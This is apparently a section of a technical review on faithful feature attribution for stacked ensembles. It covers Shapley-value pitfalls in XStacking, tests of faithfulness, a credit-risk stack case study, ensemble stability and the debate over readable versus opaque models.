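### Credit to a Shapley value is not credit to a feature

XStacking's meta-learner can still be opaque, although its columns carry the names of original features and it looks easier to explain than an ordinary one. XGBoost with 51 inputs is opaque, and so is a support vector machine with a nonlinear boundary. An analyst would need a further attribution method to find out which columns moved the prediction. The analyst might then find that income's Shapley value in the neural network raised the applicant's estimated risk by three points, which does not mean that income itself raised the risk by three points.

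This is because a feature's Shapley value also depends on the other features. The values below are for the base learner $f = x_1x_2$ and the baseline $(0,0)$.

| Instance | Shapley value of $x_1$ | Shapley value of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $(1,0)$ | 0 | 0 |
| $(0,1)$ | 0 | 0 |

The first feature equals 1 in the first two rows, but its Shapley value falls from 1/2 to 0 because the second feature changes. *InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) traces this kind of limitation to the link between Shapley values and additive models, which cannot represent interactions.

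The two columns are identical, so the meta-learner can use either one. Suppose it doubles the first and ignores the second. The stack's output is then $x_1x_2$, and at $(1,1)$ each feature should get 1/2. Crediting each column to the feature in its name gives 1 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. After retraining, the meta-learner might double the second column instead, which would reverse the ranking without changing any prediction.

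Garouani and colleagues support their claim with a qualitative analysis, in which the features XStacking identified as important matched domain expectations. Such an analysis would not reveal this error if both features were plausible causes of default, because either ranking would look reasonable.

### What would make the claim true

Crediting each column to its named feature is correct in two cases. In the first, the meta-learner is linear and gives all of a base learner's columns the same weight. The stack is then an ordinary weighted sum, and an analyst can already add up its attributions exactly, so XStacking offers no advantage. In the second, the base learners contain no interactions, so each column depends only on its own feature, and the meta-learner adds up a separate function of each column. Linear base learners contain no interactions, but decision trees and neural networks usually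 do.

Other linear meta-learners need a further tracing step. A base learner's Shapley value for feature $j$ is itself a function of all the features, so it has Shapley values of its own. If the meta-learner gives that column the weight $a_{kj}$, linearity gives

$$\phi_i(F) = \sum_k \sum_j a_{kj}\,\phi_i\big(\phi_j(f_k)\big).$$

In the example, the column for $x_1$ is the function $x_1x_2/2$. At $(1,1)$ it splits into 1/4 for each feature, and doubling these shares gives the correct 1/2 each. With a single baseline and few enough features to try every subset, this step needs no further runs of the base learners, because computing the first set of Shapley values already produced all the outputs.

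With a nonlinear meta-learner, an analyst can estimate end-to-end attributions, but must compute a new set of Shapley values for every altered input before the stack can produce an output. If one explanation takes 68,000 stack evaluations and each of those takes 68,000 evaluations of a neural network, explaining the prediction for one applicant takes about 4.6 billion network evaluations. A propagation method like that of Chen and colleagues would take less computation, but it would still have to explain each of the $K \times d$ columns in terms of the original features, and it would still be biased.

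ViaSHAP, proposed by Alkhatib and colleagues, puts the Shapley values at the output instead. A single network produces one value per feature, and the prediction is their sum, sometimes converted to a probability. During training, the method hides random subsets of features and penalises the network when the values of the remaining features do not add up to the change those features make to its output. Alkhatib and colleagues prove that a network that fully minimises this penalty gives exact Shapley values for its own predictions. Training only approximates that minimum, so the values have the right total but may divide it slightly wrongly among the features. In tests on tabular data, one version predicted about as well as leading algorithms. Unlike XStacking, ViaSHAP has no second model that can recombine the values.

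## How to tell whether an attribution is faithful to the stack

XStacking defends its explanations by noting that the important features match domain expectations. This makes the explanations plausible but doesn't show that they are faithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which an attribution reflects what the stack computes, and a faithful attribution can look absurd. If a data fault has led a credit stack to rely on application ID numbers, a faithful attribution gives the ID number a large share. An attribution that credits missed payments instead is wrong, even though it looks sensible.

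A test of faithfulness has to specify the output scale, the baseline and the value function. Together these determine the correct number for each feature, so two attributions that use different choices can differ and both be faithful. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore treats dependence on the baseline as a fault only when researchers leave the baseline unstated or present their result as the only correct one.

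An attribution can be stable, or agree with another method's, without being faithful to the stack. A rule that gave every applicant the same attributions would be perfectly stable but useless, and two methods can agree while both explain the wrong function. A faithful attribution also may not identify what causes outcomes in the world. Suppose a stack lowers its risk estimate for people who apply from a desktop computer. An attribution that credits the device is faithful, and switching devices would change the score, but it would not help anyone repay a loan.

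### Checking the total and the shares

The efficiency check adds up the attributions and compares the total with $F(x) - F(b)$. It needs almost no computation and can catch several of the mistakes described earlier, such as explaining a single base learner or mixing log-odds with probabilities. It doesn't test whether the total is divided correctly among the features, so permutation sampling and propagation, which pass by construction, can still get the shares wrong. LIME usually fails the check because its coefficients are slopes rather than shares of the total, so a failure doesn't mean its explanation is wrong.

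Comparing an attribution with exact Shapley values checks the size and sign of every number in it. This is feasible for small stacks. Pratama and Tseng's credit stack has 11 features if the encoding is treated as part of the function being explained, which gives 2,048 subsets of features. With 200 background rows and 25 fold models, exact values require about 10 million fold-model predictions per applicant, which take three and a half minutes at 20 microseconds each. However, a stack small enough to check this way may have simpler interactions than the one in use.

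A version of this check that needs less computation uses a model whose Shapley values have a simple formula. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, trained six models to predict whether medical shipments travel by air or by surface, using 5,964 records with 47 features. They compared their KernelSHAP code with the exact formula for the log-odds of their logistic regression, and the errors were below 0.000005. This rules out many coding mistakes. But a linear model has no interactions, which cause KernelSHAP's sampling error, so the check does not show how accurate the values were for their tree ensembles or neural networks.

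### Removing the top-ranked features

If the attributions are faithful, an ablation or deletion test should change the output more by replacing the top-ranked features than by replacing random ones. Balfaqih and Arief ran the test on all six models, with these average changes in predicted probability:

| Features replaced | By training averages | By random training values |
|---|---|---|
| Top five under SHAP | 18.3 points | 19.3 points |
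| Top five under LIME | 16.3 points | 17.9 points |
| Five at random | 4.7 points | 5.9 points |

They also used random training values because 43 of the 47 features are yes-or-no indicators, and no real shipment has a value like the average of 0.07. Random values keep each indicator at 0 or 1, but they can give a shipment two destination countries, or none. The gap was about the same size under both schemes, which is good evidence that SHAP and LIME found features the models use. It is weaker evidence about the attributions themselves, because beating a random order is easy and the test uses only the ranking.

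When features are removed from a stack, the output may change a lot because the meta-learner is extrapolating on an impossible input, not because those features are important. A correct attribution can also fail a test that removes features one at a time. Suppose two base learners output $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the meta-learner takes the larger. For the input $(1,1)$ and baseline $(0,0)$, each feature has a Shapley value of 1/2, yet removing either one alone leaves the output at 1.

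The replacement values can determine which attribution scores best. Chen and colleagues tested explanations of older men's mortality risk by replacing feature values with the averages among older men. Attributions computed against a baseline of older men did much better than those computed against the general population. This shows that the attributions fit the intended question, but other replacement values would have tested a different question.

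Infidelity measures whether attributions have the right sizes as well as the right order. The tester changes the input in many ways, uses the attributions to predict each change in output, and averages the squared errors. The result depends on which changes the tester chooses. At $(1,1)$, the output of $x_1x_2$ falls by 1 whether the tester sets the first feature, the second, or both to zero. If these three changes have equal weight, the Shapley values of 1/2 each predict falls of 1/2, 1/2 and 1, for an average squared error of 1/6. Attributions of 2/3 each have a lower error, 1/9, but fail the efficiency check because they add up to 4/3 when the output changes by only 1.

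Another variant, ROAR, removes the top features from the data, retrains the model and measures the loss of accuracy. Retraining avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but each repetition on the credit stack requires 25 base-learner fits and a new meta-learner, and the result describes the retrained stack, not the original. If age and years in employment are nearly interchangeable, a retrained stack can use one in place of the other and lose no accuracy, even if the original relied heavily on the one removed.

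### Scrambling the model and planting the answer

Randomisation tests change the model instead of the input. The tester replaces a model's fitted parameters with random ones, or retrains it on shuffled outcomes, and checks that the attributions change. A method whose attributions stay the same cannot be explaining the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls such tests necessary but not sufficient. It collects results only for gradient-based methods, not for KernelSHAP, TreeSHAP or LIME.

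A tester can randomise one level of a stack at a time. Randomising only the meta-learner would expose a method that explains just the strongest base learner, because its attributions would not change.

Planted-truth tests use data for which the tester knows what the model should rely on. The survey describes a version for text classifiers in which the tester inserts words that give away the answer, confirms that the trained model relies on them, and checks whether the attributions rank them near the top. The confirmation step matters especially for stacks, because one base learner may pick up the planted feature while the meta-learner cancels its effect, in which case the correct attribution is close to zero.

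When features are correlated, the truth planted in simulated data may not determine a single correct attribution. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, simulated groups of correlated features that contributed equally to the outcome, and scored methods partly by whether they gave each group member equal credit. They point out that this measures agreement with a target they chose, not recovery of a unique truth. A fitted model may use only one feature in a group, so equal credit could score well but be unfaithful to that model. A tester who writes a small stack by hand, like the products used as examples above, avoids this ambiguity because they know the exact function, but fitted stacks may behave quite differently.

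According to the survey, Tomsett and colleagues found that popular measures of faithfulness correlate only weakly, and that a method that ranks first on one measure often ranks last on another.

### What agreement between methods can show

When two methods with different weaknesses agree, a fault specific to one of them is less likely, but they may still share an error. SHAP and LIME both query the stack on unrealistic inputs, and both will faithfully explain the wrong function if the modeller applies them to a single base learner or forgets a preprocessing step. Disagreement between them doesn't necessarily mean that either is wrong, because they measure different things. Disagreement is also common; the survey cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

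Pratama and Tseng's August 2026 study is the most detailed check of this kind on a stack. They used 32,581 consumer loans, 22% of which ended in default, and kept 6,517 for testing. They chose five base learners that would make different mistakes: a deep and a shallow XGBoost model, LightGBM, CatBoost and a neural network. The meta-learner was a neural network with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units, trained on out-of-fold predictions. They explained the whole stack with SHAP's permutation estimator for 100 test applicants and with LIME for 50.

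Under SHAP, the loan amount as a share of the applicant's income had the largest average attribution, at 8.3 percentage points, followed by the loan grade (7.7) and income (4.6). Attribution was spread widely across the 17 encoded features. The top five had 67% of the total, and eight were needed to reach 80%.

| Comparison | Shared features in the top ten | Rank correlation (Kendall) |
|---|---|---|
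| SHAP and LIME, both on the stack | 8 | 0.43 |
| Pairs of base learners, both under SHAP | 8.6 on average | 0.78 on average |

Sharing eight of ten features is only modest evidence that SHAP and LIME agree, because two random top-ten lists drawn from 17 features would share about six on average, and eight or more about one time in twenty. The correlation of 0.43 covers only the eight shared features. The two methods put 20 of the 28 pairs of these features in the same order and eight in the opposite order, which is not statistically significant ($p = 0.18$). With so few features, the correlation would have to reach 0.64 to be significant at the 5% level, so the study could not have detected moderate agreement. The disagreement at the top of the lists is more worrying. The methods shared only one of their top three features, and home ownership, which LIME ranked first, came eleventh under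 SHAP.

The two sets of scores may differ partly because they measure different things. A yes-or-no feature that applies to few people can have a steep slope and still get a small average share. Sampling error and the different numbers of applicants may also have contributed, and the study did not separate these causes. Pratama and Tseng nevertheless averaged the two sets of scores for written explanations, though they concede that the averaged ranking is not a consensus.

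The base learners agreed much more closely. All five ranked the loan grade and the loan's share of income in their top three, and they disagreed mostly about rare categories, such as loans for business ventures. But this comparison applies one method to five models trained on the same data, four of them boosted trees. Although it supports the claim that the main drivers do not depend on one type of model, it cannot show that the stack's own attributions are faithful, because it leaves out the meta-learner.

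### Why the sign for income kept changing

Pratama and Tseng also counted how often each feature's attribution had its most common sign across the 100 applicants. The figure was 79% for the loan's share of income, 76% for the loan grade, 59% for the loan amount and 53% for income. They describe income's sign as close to a coin flip and warn that explanations such as "income raised the risk" do not generalise from one applicant to another.

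They ascribe part of the variation to legitimate interaction. For example, higher income might lower the predicted risk for a small loan and raise it for a large one. They leave out a simpler cause, which is that the sign of an attribution can depend on whether the applicant's income is above or below average. Suppose a model lowers the predicted risk by one point for every $5,000 of income, and the average income in the background data is $60,000. An applicant who earns $40,000 gets an attribution of +4, and one who earns $80,000 gets −4. This model has no interactions and the attributions have no noise, yet the signs split roughly in half. So a figure of 53% is not by itself evidence of unreliability.

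The third possible cause is noise in the estimates. The study compared explanations for different applicants, not repeated explanations for the same applicant, so it can't distinguish noise from the other two causes. An analyst could do so in three steps.

1. Explain the same applicant several times, with new random orders and background rows. If the sign changes, the estimate is too noisy to support a claim about direction.
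2. For the signs that hold, plot the attribution for income against income. A single curve that crosses zero near the background average means that the sign depends on whether the applicant earns more or less than the comparison group.
3. Look for applicants with the same income and different attributions. If the differences persist across reruns, they come from interactions in the stack.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* how large the noise can be. They explained one confident loan refusal twice, using the same trained model and the same method. The first run ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest. The second ranked three different features highest: savings, the checking account and credit history. To find the source of such disagreements, they retrained the model with the explainer fixed, then kept the model fixed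 and drew new sets of 100 background rows. Retraining generally mattered more on small data sets, and the explainer mattered more on large ones. The credit-risk data set is closer in size to their large sets, so rerunning the explainer would be a sensible first check, although Pratama and Tseng used 200 background rows rather than 100.

Hwang and colleagues also warn against measuring stability by the distance between attribution vectors, because that distance can be small even when the top features have swapped ranks. Condensing the background rows into a few cluster centres made reruns more consistent, but the results could differ sharply from those based on the full training data. Balfaqih and Arief used 25 such centres.

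Unstable attributions can also be faithful. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) points out that SHAP values can be stable only where the model is, because they add up to the prediction minus a constant (the efficiency property). If the prediction jumps, at least one attribution must change. In the credit stack, perturbing the inputs by about 1% moved the predicted probability by 7.8 percentage points on average, so similar applicants must sometimes get different attributions. A method that smoothed these differences away would hide a real defect of the stack.

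Pratama and Tseng report that attributions within five groups of applicants had a coefficient of variation of 1.15, meaning their standard deviation was larger than their mean. Because this measure divides by the mean, it becomes large whenever positive and negative attributions nearly cancel, as they probably do for income.

### Accurate about the stack, silent about prior defaults

In a logistic regression that Pratama and Tseng fitted for comparison, the interest rate and a record of earlier default were among the strongest signs of risk. In the stack's attributions, the interest rate ranked twelfth of 17 features and the default record sixteenth, with an average attribution of 0.2 points. Pratama and Tseng's explanation is that the loan grade, an internal rating, already reflects the applicant's credit history, so the stack relies little on the default record itself.

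If that is right, the attribution is faithful, but a refusal letter based on it could still mislead. An applicant whose earlier default led to a poor grade would learn that the grade raised the estimated risk, but nothing about the default. The grade is like the fraud score in the bank example, except that the model behind it is outside the stack, so only someone with access to the grading rule could trace the credit further back. The observational value function would give the default record more credit, because the record is correlated with the grade.

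Pratama and Tseng did not test their account of the grade. They describe the grade both as a function of the interest rate and as what determines the interest rate, so at least one of these descriptions is incomplete.

Software can also introduce errors when it turns faithful attributions into prose. Pratama and Tseng gave Phi-2, a small language model from 2023, the averaged SHAP and LIME scores for one applicant and asked for a short explanation. The applicant earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture, and the stack estimated a 94% risk of default. The generated text attributed the risk to age, income and the venture, although all three had lowered the estimate according to the scores. It left out the loan amount, which had raised the estimate most. An automatic comparison of each named feature and its direction with the scores would have caught these errors.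 One case with a small, old model is weak evidence of how often current models make such mistakes.

### Whether ensembles make attributions more stable

Averaging models should make attributions steadier. Suppose retraining changes a feature's attribution in each of $M$ models with variance $\sigma^2$, and the changes in any two models have correlation $\rho$. By linearity, the attribution for the plain average of the models has variance

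$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\right).$$

The average of five models with a pairwise correlation of 0.5 has 60% of the variance of a single model. Adding models reduces the variance less when the models are more strongly correlated.

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, measured how much attributions change when a neural network is retrained with small differences. For each of five tabular data sets, they trained 500 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and another 500 that differed by one omitted training row. They compared the networks' saliency maps, which record how steeply the output responds to each input. On German credit data, two networks with different starting weights shared on average just over one of their top five features for the same applicant. Agreement rose steadily as they added networks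 to an ensemble, up to the 20 they tried. Across data sets, ensembling roughly doubled agreement on key measures. Their selective ensembles also give no prediction when the vote is too close, which raised agreement further where many votes were close.

Each network in those ensembles had one vote, and the saliency maps were averaged over the networks. A vote count has no useful gradient, so the averaged maps describe the networks' average score rather than the vote that determines the prediction.

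Caraker and colleagues found that independence between models matters more than model size for consistent feature rankings. When two features are nearly interchangeable, a boosted model's first tree picks one almost arbitrarily. Later trees fit the remaining errors, in which the chosen feature keeps a slight advantage, so it accumulates importance. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9, feature rankings from repeated runs had an agreement score of 0.958 for the best single model, 0.938 for one very large model, and about 0.977 for SHAP values averaged over independently trained models. On breast-cancer data, averaging raised the score from 0.376 to 0.925. A stack's base learners also train separately, but a stack usually has only a few, while these averages used up to 30 models.

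*First-Mover Bias* and *Selective Ensembles* both measure averages, but the members of an ensemble can still differ widely. In *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026), bagging gave the most stable predictions, yet on heart-disease data, blood pressure ranked at the top in one member model and near the bottom in others. If an analyst explained one member in place of the ensemble, the explanation would vary just as much depending on which member they chose.

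The choice of measure also affects how ensembles compare with single models. In Balfaqih and Arief's study, the tree ensembles kept their top five features more consistently across retraining than a simple neural network did. The average overlap, which is the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features in either list, was 0.80 and 0.76 for the ensembles and 0.38 for the network. Over all 47 features, however, the logistic regression had the most stable ranking, at 0.92 against 0.76 to 0.79 for the ensembles, whose many unimportant features kept changing places.

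### When a stable attribution is unfaithful

A more stable ranking can be less faithful. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when features are interchangeable, no ranking can be faithful to each trained model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning free of ties. For example, retraining can produce one model that relies more on income and another, equally accurate, that relies more on the ratio of debt to income. A faithful ranking must put income first for one model and second for the other, so it changes with retraining. The only way to avoid this conflict is to declare the features tied. The proof assistant Lean has checked the theorem.

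The researchers recommend averaging the absolute SHAP values of at least 25 separately trained models and reporting near-equal features as tied. In simulations, this cut the rate at which two correlated features swapped places from 16–19% to 3–4%. But the average describes what training on these data typically produces, not the model that refused a particular applicant. For debugging a deployed model, they advise reporting its own SHAP values with a warning about instability.

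If a lender's deployed model is itself an ensemble, such as the plain average of 25 models, averaging the members' signed attributions gives the exact attribution of the deployed model, and it is stable as well. The theorem still holds, because interchangeable features end up nearly tied. Averaging absolute values does not give the exact attribution. If a feature has an attribution of +3 in one model and −3 in another, its attribution in the averaged model is 0, but the average absolute value is 3. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) points out that, for importance scores based on prediction error, averaging the members' scores is not generally equivalent to scoring the ensemble and cannot remove the bias from the members' own errors.

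Stacks get only part of this benefit. A meta-learner that puts most of its weight on one base learner averages very little, and weights such as 2 and −1 increase independent variation in the base learners' attributions. The weights can also change when the stack is retrained. A nonlinear meta-learner adds its own variation, which the formula for plain averages does not cover.

### Comparing a stack with its own base learners

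There is little direct evidence on stacks. *ERP-RiskBench* (Mishra, 2026) tested models that detect fraud and rule violations in company purchasing. Its stack combined XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and a random forest under a logistic regression, and Mishra computed SHAP importance rankings for the stack and its base learners. Across five training folds, the rankings of the top 20 features had an average correlation above 0.85 both for the stack and for LightGBM alone. These results show no clear effect of stacking on the stability of the rankings.

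Training sets in five-fold cross-validation overlap heavily, which raises the correlations for every model in the comparison. The study's other statistics also need caution, because Mishra reports $p$-values as low as 0.008 from a paired rank test on five folds, when the smallest two-sided value possible with five pairs is 0.0625.

*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) combines image models by bagging and by stacking, and shows example attributions for the ensembles beside those for single models. These examples can reveal large differences, but they cannot show which attribution is closer to what its model computes.

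None of these studies measures whether a stack's attributions are less faithful than those of its base learners. An analyst could test this with the exact calculation described above for the 11-feature credit stack. The same runs would give reference values for the stack and all five base learners, so the analyst could compare any estimator's error on the stack with its errors on the base learners at the same computing budget. The calculation would take about six hours for 100 applicants.

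## Whether the accuracy of stacking costs faithfulness

The common belief that accuracy must be paid for in faithfulness combines three claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it would need | Evidence that exists |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate models are less readable | The best readable and the best opaque models, compared on the same data | Many comparisons, with gaps from zero to large |
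| More accurate stacks are harder to attribute exactly | Simple and complex meta-learners on the same base learners, with the accuracy and the cost of exact attribution for each | Complexity theorems, and a few accuracy comparisons |
| More accurate stacks get less faithful attributions in practice | The error of one attribution method on several stacks, measured against exact values | No direct evidence |

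One of the three claims can be true of a model when another is false. For example, nobody can read a boosted-tree model with 500 trees, yet TreeSHAP computes its Shapley values exactly. All three claims matter only if stacking improves accuracy enough to justify a sacrifice.

### What stacking added in credit scoring

Pratama and Tseng compared their stack with seven other models on the 6,517 test loans, of which 1,422 ended in default. Four of the eight models show the pattern.

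| Model | AUC | Missed defaults | Good applicants refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack | 0.9539 | 364 | 40 |
| Random forest | 0.9396 | 370 | 44 |
| XGBoost | 0.9358 | 410 | 22 |
| Logistic regression | 0.8663 | 473 | 570 |

Moving from logistic regression to a random forest added 0.073 to the AUC, and stacking added another 0.014. The second gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Treating the two AUCs as independent gives a $p$-value of 0.016, and this overstates the uncertainty because both models scored the same loans.

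The gain in decisions is much smaller. Pratama and Tseng set each model's threshold to maximise its F1 score on the training data, and the stack then caught six more defaults than the forest and wrongly refused four fewer applicants. If a missed default costs ten times as much as a wrong refusal, the stack's errors cost 1.7% less than the forest's and 31% less than the logistic regression's. The saving over the forest is also below 2% if the ratio is five or twenty.

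A lender could probably benefit more from the stack by using a lower threshold. The stack refuses applicants whose estimated risk is above 36%, but with a cost ratio of ten and accurate probabilities, the cheapest policy is to refuse anyone above 1/11, or about 9%. Pratama and Tseng point out that a better ranking gives the stack more room to improve at such a threshold. The lender would first have to correct the stack's probabilities, which failed the study's calibration test.

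These figures don't isolate the effect of the meta-learner. The random forest is not one of the stack's base learners, and the comparison doesn't include LightGBM or CatBoost on its own, or a plain average of the five base learners. Some of the 0.014 may come from a strong base learner or from averaging. The 0.073 is also a poor estimate of the accuracy lost by choosing a readable model, because logistic regression is one of the least flexible.

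### What a linear meta-learner gave up in the taxi study

Schleibaum and colleagues fitted four meta-learners to the same three base learners, so their results show how much accuracy is gained by combining models and how much more by combining them nonlinearly. The table gives the mean absolute error per trip in seconds.

| Model | New York | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Best base learner (neural network) | 178.2 | 169.8 |
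| Stack with linear regression | 172.2 | 171.2 |
| Stack with XGBoost | 173.7 | 172.7 |
| Stack with random forest | 183.2 | 183.7 |
| Stack with neural network | 169.4 | 168.0 |

In New York, the neural meta-learner reduced the error by 8.8 seconds per trip and the linear one by 6.0, about two thirds as much. The linear stack's attributions are an exact weighted sum of the base learners' attributions, although an analyst would still have to estimate those of the neural base learner. The neural meta-learner reduced the error by 2.8 seconds more than the linear one but gave up this exact sum.

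In Washington, the linear stack was 1.4 seconds worse than the best base learner. A weighted sum can always match its best member by giving it a weight of 1 and the others 0, so the problem was how the weights were fitted. Linear regression minimises squared errors, which a few very long trips heavily influence, while the table reports absolute errors. Choosing weights that minimise absolute errors might have helped, and the stack would still have been a weighted sum.

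The neural meta-learner improved on the best base learner by only 1.8 seconds there, and its average percentage error was slightly worse, at 24.6% against 24.4%. Schleibaum and colleagues suggest that the smaller data set and a weak XGBoost base learner limited the gain.

In both cities, the linear meta-learner was more accurate than XGBoost and the random forest, which are much harder to explain. The researchers did not tune the meta-learners, so tuning might change the ranking. But a modeller who chooses a complex meta-learner without testing a linear one may lose both accuracy and exact attributions.

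### Weighted averages in a large benchmark

*TabArena* offers broader evidence that combining models helps. On its 51 data sets, a simulated ensemble of all the benchmark's models beat every individual model. It also beat AutoGluon, which can build multi-layer stacks and had four hours to train on each data set. The simulated ensemble was a weighted average of its members' predictions, so on the scale used for averaging, its attributions are the weighted sum of its members' attributions.

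The comparison shows that a system can reach the top of a demanding benchmark without a nonlinear meta-learner. It does not show that averaging is better than stacking, because the simulated ensemble could use types of model that AutoGluon did not. Explaining an averaged ensemble exactly may still take a lot of computation, since it requires an exact attribution for every member with a non-zero weight, including the neural networks.

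The advantage of large ensembles over the best single models may also be shrinking. TabArena uses Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means an expected win rate of 91%. If the 2026 ratings published with AutoGluon use the same scale, AutoGluon's 30-point lead over the single foundation model TabFM means an expected win rate of about 54%.

### How close readable models come

Additive models are a fairer test of readability than logistic regression. They learn a curve for each feature and add up the curves' values, so a person can plot every curve and see how the model reached its output. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) learns the curves by boosting and can add terms for selected pairs of features.

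For a purely additive model $F(x) = c + \sum_j h_j(x_j)$, the Shapley values need no sampling:

$$\phi_j = h_j(x_j) - h_j(b_j).$$

For a term that involves a pair of features, the only extra step is to average over the two possible orders of those features. For a classifier, the explanation is exact for the log-odds, as it is in a stack with a logistic meta-learner.

On average, EBMs are about as accurate as boosted trees. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) reports a mean AUC of 0.9188 for the EBM on 40 data sets, against 0.9174 for LightGBM and 0.9168 for XGBoost. On the 24 real data sets, LightGBM was slightly ahead, at 0.9094 against 0.9080. In a study of heart-disease screening from survey answers, *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), the EBM's AUC was 0.8430, and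 the best comparison model, a foundation model called TabICL, reached 0.8440. The EBM scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL took 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

The gaps are larger on other data sets. *XNNTab* (2025) compares XGBoost with XNNTab, a neural network designed to be readable, on seven data sets. XNNTab's F1 score was almost the same as XGBoost's on one (0.752 against 0.750) but clearly lower on another (0.878 against 0.942). Logistic regression did far worse on some of them, scoring 0.358 on one where XGBoost scored 0.974. The accuracy lost by choosing a readable model therefore depends on the data and on which readable model the modeller uses.

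These studies compare readable models with single opaque models, not with stacks. If stacking adds about 0.01 to the AUC of boosted trees, an EBM that matches the trees would score about 0.01 below the stack. Nobody has reported an EBM's result on Pratama and Tseng's split of the credit data, so the accuracy lost by using a readable model there remains unknown.

### Why higher accuracy need not worsen attributions

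The computation needed for exact attribution depends on the number of features and the structure of the stack, not on its accuracy. The credit stack, for example, requires outputs for the same 2,048 feature subsets whether its meta-learner is good or bad. A complex meta-learner rules out the shortcut of adding up attributions, and the taxi results show that it may not improve accuracy. XStacking, by contrast, reports accuracy gains, but with inputs that make end-to-end attribution take far more computation.

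The effect of stacking on the faithfulness of attributions is harder to predict in practice. Sampling methods make errors because features interact. A nonlinear meta-learner can add interactions, which would increase the error, but averaging can weaken interactions that only one base learner learned by chance. A plain average could therefore be both more accurate and easier to attribute than any of its base learners.

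Existing experiments do not settle whether more accurate stacks have less faithful explanations. In their mortality study, Chen and colleagues compared three meta-learners of increasing accuracy but did not measure attribution error separately for each stack. Pratama and Tseng found that small changes to the inputs moved their stack's output considerably, but they gave no comparable figure for the random forest.

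The exact calculation proposed for the 11-feature credit stack could also show, with little extra computation, whether the error in the permutation estimates rises with a stack's accuracy. An analyst could save the base learners' outputs, run several meta-learners on them, and compare each resulting stack's exact Shapley values with its permutation estimates.

### Rudin's case for readable models

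Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that lenders, courts and hospitals should use models that are readable from the start rather than explain opaque ones. In her view, explaining black boxes is "likely to perpetuate bad practices" and could cause serious harm.

Rudin argues that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched it everywhere would be the model itself. She also disputes that readable models are necessarily less accurate, especially on tables whose features have clear meanings. Many different models often predict about equally well on such data, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. She argues that if the set of good models is large, it probably includes a readable one.

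The argument about wrong explanations is strongest against a surrogate model meant to reproduce the stack. A Shapley value describes only how one difference in output divides among the features. It can be exactly right and still omit what the reader most needs to know. For the product $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, attributions of 1/2 each are correct, but they do not show that removing either feature would reduce the output to zero, which the reader could check directly in a readable model.

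The argument from many good models is empirical, and the EBM results support it on average. The data set where *XNNTab*'s best readable model trailed XGBoost by 0.064 is a counterexample among the models tried. A better readable model might exist for that data set, but a modeller cannot work out how to find it from the size of the set of good models.

Equally accurate models can also make different predictions for the same person. In the heart-disease study, the EBM's predictions correlated at about 0.99 with those of the tree-based models but only 0.83 with those of the foundation models, although all had nearly the same AUC. Replacing an opaque model with an equally accurate readable one can therefore change who is flagged for treatment or refused a loan. This is not a reason to prefer the opaque model, because its decisions depend just as much on the choice of model. But the readable reasons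 explain only one model's decision, and the data may support other reasons too.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, offer a more direct reply to Rudin. They tested how much of an opaque model's behaviour they could rebuild from its explanations. For SHAP, they smoothed the attributions into one curve per feature, read each curve at a new case's feature values, and added the results. They used four types of model and reported these average AUCs on the classification data sets:

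| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Opaque models | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted to the outcomes | 0.900 |
| Predictor rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |

The explanations were almost as informative about the outcome as the readable additive model, and the opaque models were more accurate than both. Selbæk and Hammer conclude that their results count somewhat against Rudin's position, but they do not claim to settle the debate, which also concerns a person's ability to contest a decision.

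Their results can also support the opposite conclusion. The opaque models' advantage over the additive model comes from interactions between features, which curves for single features cannot show. The curves therefore leave out what justified using an opaque model. Across all 13 real data sets, the SHAP curves reproduced about 80% of the variance in the opaque models' predictions, leaving a larger gap than the AUCs suggest. SHAP values for a single case do include the effects of interactions, which the smoothing averages out, but they don't identify which features interacted.

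### Distilling a stack into one model

Distillation trains a single surrogate model to imitate a stack. If the surrogate replaces the stack, only the surrogate needs explaining. If the stack stays in use and the surrogate only explains it, every difference between the two is a potential error in the explanation.

The surrogate $s$ usually minimises its average disagreement with the stack over $m$ inputs, plus a penalty for complexity:

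$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell\big(F(x_i), s(x_i)\big) + \lambda\,R(s).$$

Here $\ell$ measures the disagreement on one input, for example as a squared difference. The term $R(s)$ might count the leaves of a tree, and $\lambda$ sets how much simplicity matters. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) notes that surrogates often become too complex to read as they imitate the model more closely.

Fakoor, Mueller and colleagues (2020) distilled AutoGluon stacks, many containing over 100 models, in *Fast, Accurate, and Simple Models for Tabular Data via Augmented Distillation*.

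1. Train the stack on the original data.
2. Create extra inputs by starting from real rows and replacing one feature at a time with a value that is likely given the other features.
3. Run the stack on these inputs and record its outputs.
4. Train the surrogate on the real rows with their true outcomes and on the extra rows with the stack's outputs.

Ten extra rows were created for each real one, up to a million. A table with 1,000 rows gives the stack's output at only 1,000 points, so the surrogate has to estimate the rest. The extra rows leave less to estimate, but they can distort the surrogate if they do not resemble real cases.

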